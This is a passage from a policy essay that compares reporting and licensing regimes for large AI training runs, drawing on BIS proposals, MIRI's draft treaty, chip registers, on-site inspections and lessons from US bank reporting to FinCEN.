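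Some readers may not have seen the framework as a licensing system. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes the requirement as registration with the oversight body. The difference matters because an agency can keep a register without refusing anyone.

Scher and colleagues define a training run much more precisely, as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Further training of a finished model has its own limit of $10^{23}$ operations, to prevent anyone from greatly improving a powerful existing model. Because approval is necessary above $10^{22}$ operations, inspectors would see each round if a developer tried several just below the $10^{23}$ limit. The draft also specifies how to account for number format, which BIS left open. Developers would count the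 operations they actually performed or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever was higher.

Anderljung and colleagues point out that a government could license companies instead of training runs. It would then check a developer's security and risk management once, and renew the license from time to time. That would avoid arguments about where one run ends and the next begins, but the agency would learn less about any particular model.

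Licensing customers would suit cloud computing, because a provider could refuse to rent more than a set number of chips to a customer without a license. But a developer could get around this by dividing its work among providers, a weakness Egan and Heim also found in customer checks. Data centers are the easiest unit to define, because they stay in one place and have an owner. But regulators would learn little about what tenants are doing from licensing the building, unless the owner had to turn away unlicensed customers. Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches, allowing large clusters only in declared facilities and requiring approval for the larger training runs inside them.

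### Finding unlicensed clusters

A developer has more reason to hide from a licensing agency than from one that only collects reports, because the licensing agency might refuse a license. BIS's proposals relied on companies to identify themselves or on cloud providers to notice what their customers were doing, which is difficult for the reasons given in the previous section.

Scher and colleagues propose tracking the chips. Within 120 days, each country would hand over a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, giving its location and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. Each country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so an owner could not remove working chips from the register by claiming they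 were broken and then use them elsewhere.

The limit of 16 chips is far below BIS's cluster threshold of $10^{20}$ operations per second. At the 16-bit speed that Scher and colleagues use,

$$\frac{10^{20}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6{,}300.$$

A site with 100,000 H100s has enough chips for nearly 5,900 separate clusters of 17, each of which would exceed the limit.

Nobody knows how many clusters of that size exist, but Epoch AI's data allow a crude estimate. In May 2026, the data included 22 sites with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s and 32 with at least 51,000, so cutting the limit roughly in half raised the number of sites by 45 percent. The table is based on the assumption that each further halving would raise the number by another 45 percent. It also includes what Scher and colleagues say about how hard the sites would be to find.

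| Smallest cluster covered | Sites worldwide | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 22 | Easy |
| 10,000 | about 80 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | about 290 | Unclear |
| 16 | about 2,800 | Possibly very hard |

The last estimate is probably much too low because Epoch AI looks for giant data centers, while three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed MIRI's limit. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those 24 chips cost about $750,000, which many universities and medium-sized companies can afford.

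The treaty would require owners to move smaller clusters into monitored facilities and use them remotely, so inspectors would not have thousands of sites to visit. Somebody would still have to find the clusters whose owners didn't comply.

A license for runs above $10^{26}$ operations would not need a limit as low as MIRI's 16 H100s, which would take about 200 years to complete such a run, even at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. MIRI's limit is so low because its threshold for approval is 10,000 times lower than BIS's reporting threshold. Completing a $10^{26}$-operation run in a reasonable time would require at least around 10,000 chips, so an agency could concentrate on perhaps a hundred sites.

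The limit might have to fall further as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A country that didn't want to do this would have to accept that its licensing system would gradually let through more capable models.

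### Inspections

BIS had more power to check companies' answers than it proposed to use. Section 705 of the DPA covers inspections of "premises or property" as well as records, according to the Federal Register notice for the quarterly reporting rule. BIS could therefore have argued for visits to data centers without a new statute, but it proposed only written questions.

Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a training run of more than $10^{22}$ operations would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only permitted methods. Inspectors could later rerun part of the declared work to see whether it produced the same result. They could also limit the network speed between chips, because training needs much faster connections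 than running a finished model.

A domestic license wouldn't require Chinese inspectors in American data centers, which would be hard to get through Congress. Resident inspectors are already common in other American industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant, Scher and colleagues note, and meat companies can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Putting two inspectors at each of the 20 American sites with more than 100,000 chips would take 40 people. They would cost little compared with the value of the sites, though an agency would probably need more people to watch computer logs around the clock than to watch a reactor.

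The US already has a comparable system for dangerous germs. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins must register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues cite it as a precedent for overseeing the development of AI models as well as their sale. The comparison is imperfect because scientists know which pathogens are dangerous before ordering them, while a developer knows much less about a model it hasn't trained yet.

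### Stopping a run

The 2024 proposals gave Commerce no way to stop a training run in time. Under MIRI's draft, an international technical body could order a pause if monitoring turned up worrying abilities, and could request copies of the partly trained model to test. The need to pause a run is the strongest argument for licensing each run, because an agency that can only withdraw a company's license would have to shut down all the company's training over one model, and would probably hesitate to do it.

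But waiting for approval costs money. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at $2 an hour per chip, costs $4.8 million a day. Leaving it idle during a 30-day review would cost the developer $144 million, about twice what Jack Clark estimated for a run of $10^{26}$ operations. The developer could use the chips for other work, but one of the largest clusters can now finish such a run in about two days, and no agency is likely to review an application that quickly. MIRI's draft sets no deadline for inspectors' decisions. An American statute could require a decision within a fixed time, or let a licensed developer start at once and let the agency pause the run later.

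### Who would judge the applications

By BIS's estimate, with its multiplication error corrected, the government would have spent 10,000 hours a year handling notices under the cloud customer rule, the work of only about five full-time employees. That may be enough to file reports and ask questions, but to refuse a license, officials would also have to decide whether a company's security and testing are good enough, and defend the decision if the company goes to court.

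Anderljung and colleagues worry that a licensing agency without its own experts would depend on the companies it regulates for information and end up serving their interests. They suggest hiring independent experts, rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. They also warned in 2023 that there were no settled safety standards or reliable tests for dangerous abilities. An agency would need both to avoid refusing licenses based on its officials' impressions.

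### The record of bank reporting

Banks have reported customers' transactions to the government for decades, so their experience gives some idea of what large-scale reporting achieves. They file a report with the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) on any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a separate report when a transaction looks suspicious. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 banks and other businesses file reports. In fiscal year 2025 they filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, and officials searched FinCEN's database nearly 64 million times.

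Investigators do use bank reports, but relatively few cases begin with one. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) describes a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies in which more than 72 percent of staff said they had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations that the tax authorities opened began with a bank report, although 88.6 percent had a main subject who appeared in at least one. Cash reports accounted for only about 9 percent of the investigations that began with a bank report, and so for about 1 percent of all the investigations.

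Bank reports seem to be better at filling in details about people already under suspicion than at identifying new suspects. This matters for AI because Biden's order was meant to reveal training runs the government didn't know about. Suspicious activity reports, which require a bank to use its judgment, start many more cases than cash reports, which only require it to apply a threshold.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main database to access about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. One reason so few were accessed is that the $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and at least 90 percent of the reports would not have been required. A fixed compute threshold would also become too low, but in years instead of decades.

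The usefulness of the reports is also hard to judge. Law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports helped. FinCEN does survey the agencies, but GAO found response rates of only 2 to 10 percent between 2018 and 2022.

Under the quarterly reporting rule, officials could have read every report, at least at first, because fifteen companies filing four times a year would have produced only 60. The cloud customer rule carried more risk of useless reports. Its heavy penalties and "should know" standard would have led a cautious provider to report any customer it wasn't sure of.

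GAO estimated that 11 banks spent between about $14,000 and $21 million each on compliance in 2018. Checking customers' identities made up 29 percent of the cost on average. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest.

The 2024 proposals had no system for cloud providers to share information with one another about AI training, and the one in banking would have been worth copying. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information about possible money laundering or terrorism, and over 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned this sharing. A similar system could let cloud providers add up the computing used by a customer that had split its training among them.

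### Surviving a change of president

Even if a statute had required the AI reports, the officials carrying it out might have ended them. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to tell FinCEN who ultimately owned them. In August 2026, FinCEN issued a rule permanently ending that duty for American companies and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted. Foreign companies covered by the law still have to report their foreign owners.

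Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the database for their own customer checks. A cloud provider trying to find the foreign owner of a Delaware company would also be without it. Deleting the records also makes the decision harder to reverse, because a later administration would have to collect them again.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which rested on export control law, lasted four months before Commerce stopped enforcing it. A licensing statute would therefore need to limit officials' power to grant blanket exemptions, and preferably let others challenge officials for not enforcing it. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent oversight body, which might be harder for a president to redirect, though how much harder would depend on how Congress and the courts treated its leaders. The MONITOR Act would require approval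 by statute for releasing advanced models, but not for training them.

### Whether reporting leads to licensing

Supporters see reporting as the sensible place to start. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a government that doesn't understand an industry is likely to regulate the wrong things, and that rules made too early could lock in bad ideas. Reports could also show that licensing is unnecessary, for example if every developer near the threshold already had good security.

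The government could use the reports to build a licensing system, as critics worry, but bank reporting hasn't led to one. Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for bank reports more than fifty years ago, and people still don't need the government's permission to deposit cash. A government can also require licenses without collecting reports first. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule without finishing either of its reporting rules.

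The fear that licensing would protect large companies is better founded. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen established firms, and suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply. Altman's support for licensing made the fear more plausible, because OpenAI could afford lawyers and safety teams that a new competitor could not. The GAO figures on small banks also support it.

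How serious this is depends mostly on the threshold. A developer that can spend $69 million or more on a run of $10^{26}$ operations can probably afford to apply for a license. But MIRI's threshold is $10^{22}$ operations, which sixteen H100s reach in about a week. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs roughly $5,600. A graduate student could spend that much on an experiment, and would need two governments to approve it.

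Other critics doubt that the government would gain much from collecting so many secrets. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) called the proposed measures ineffective, but that objection applies much more strongly to hackers than to the few customers who can rent enough chips for a large training run.

Both reporting and licensing carry a risk of leaks, but licensing could reduce it in one way. Under the reporting rules, BIS would have gathered every leading developer's answers in one place, while MIRI's draft would let inspectors examine code and data at the data center but not take any storage devices away. An agency that collected reports could also protect the most sensitive material this way, by asking companies to keep their test results and security plans on site and sending someone to read them.
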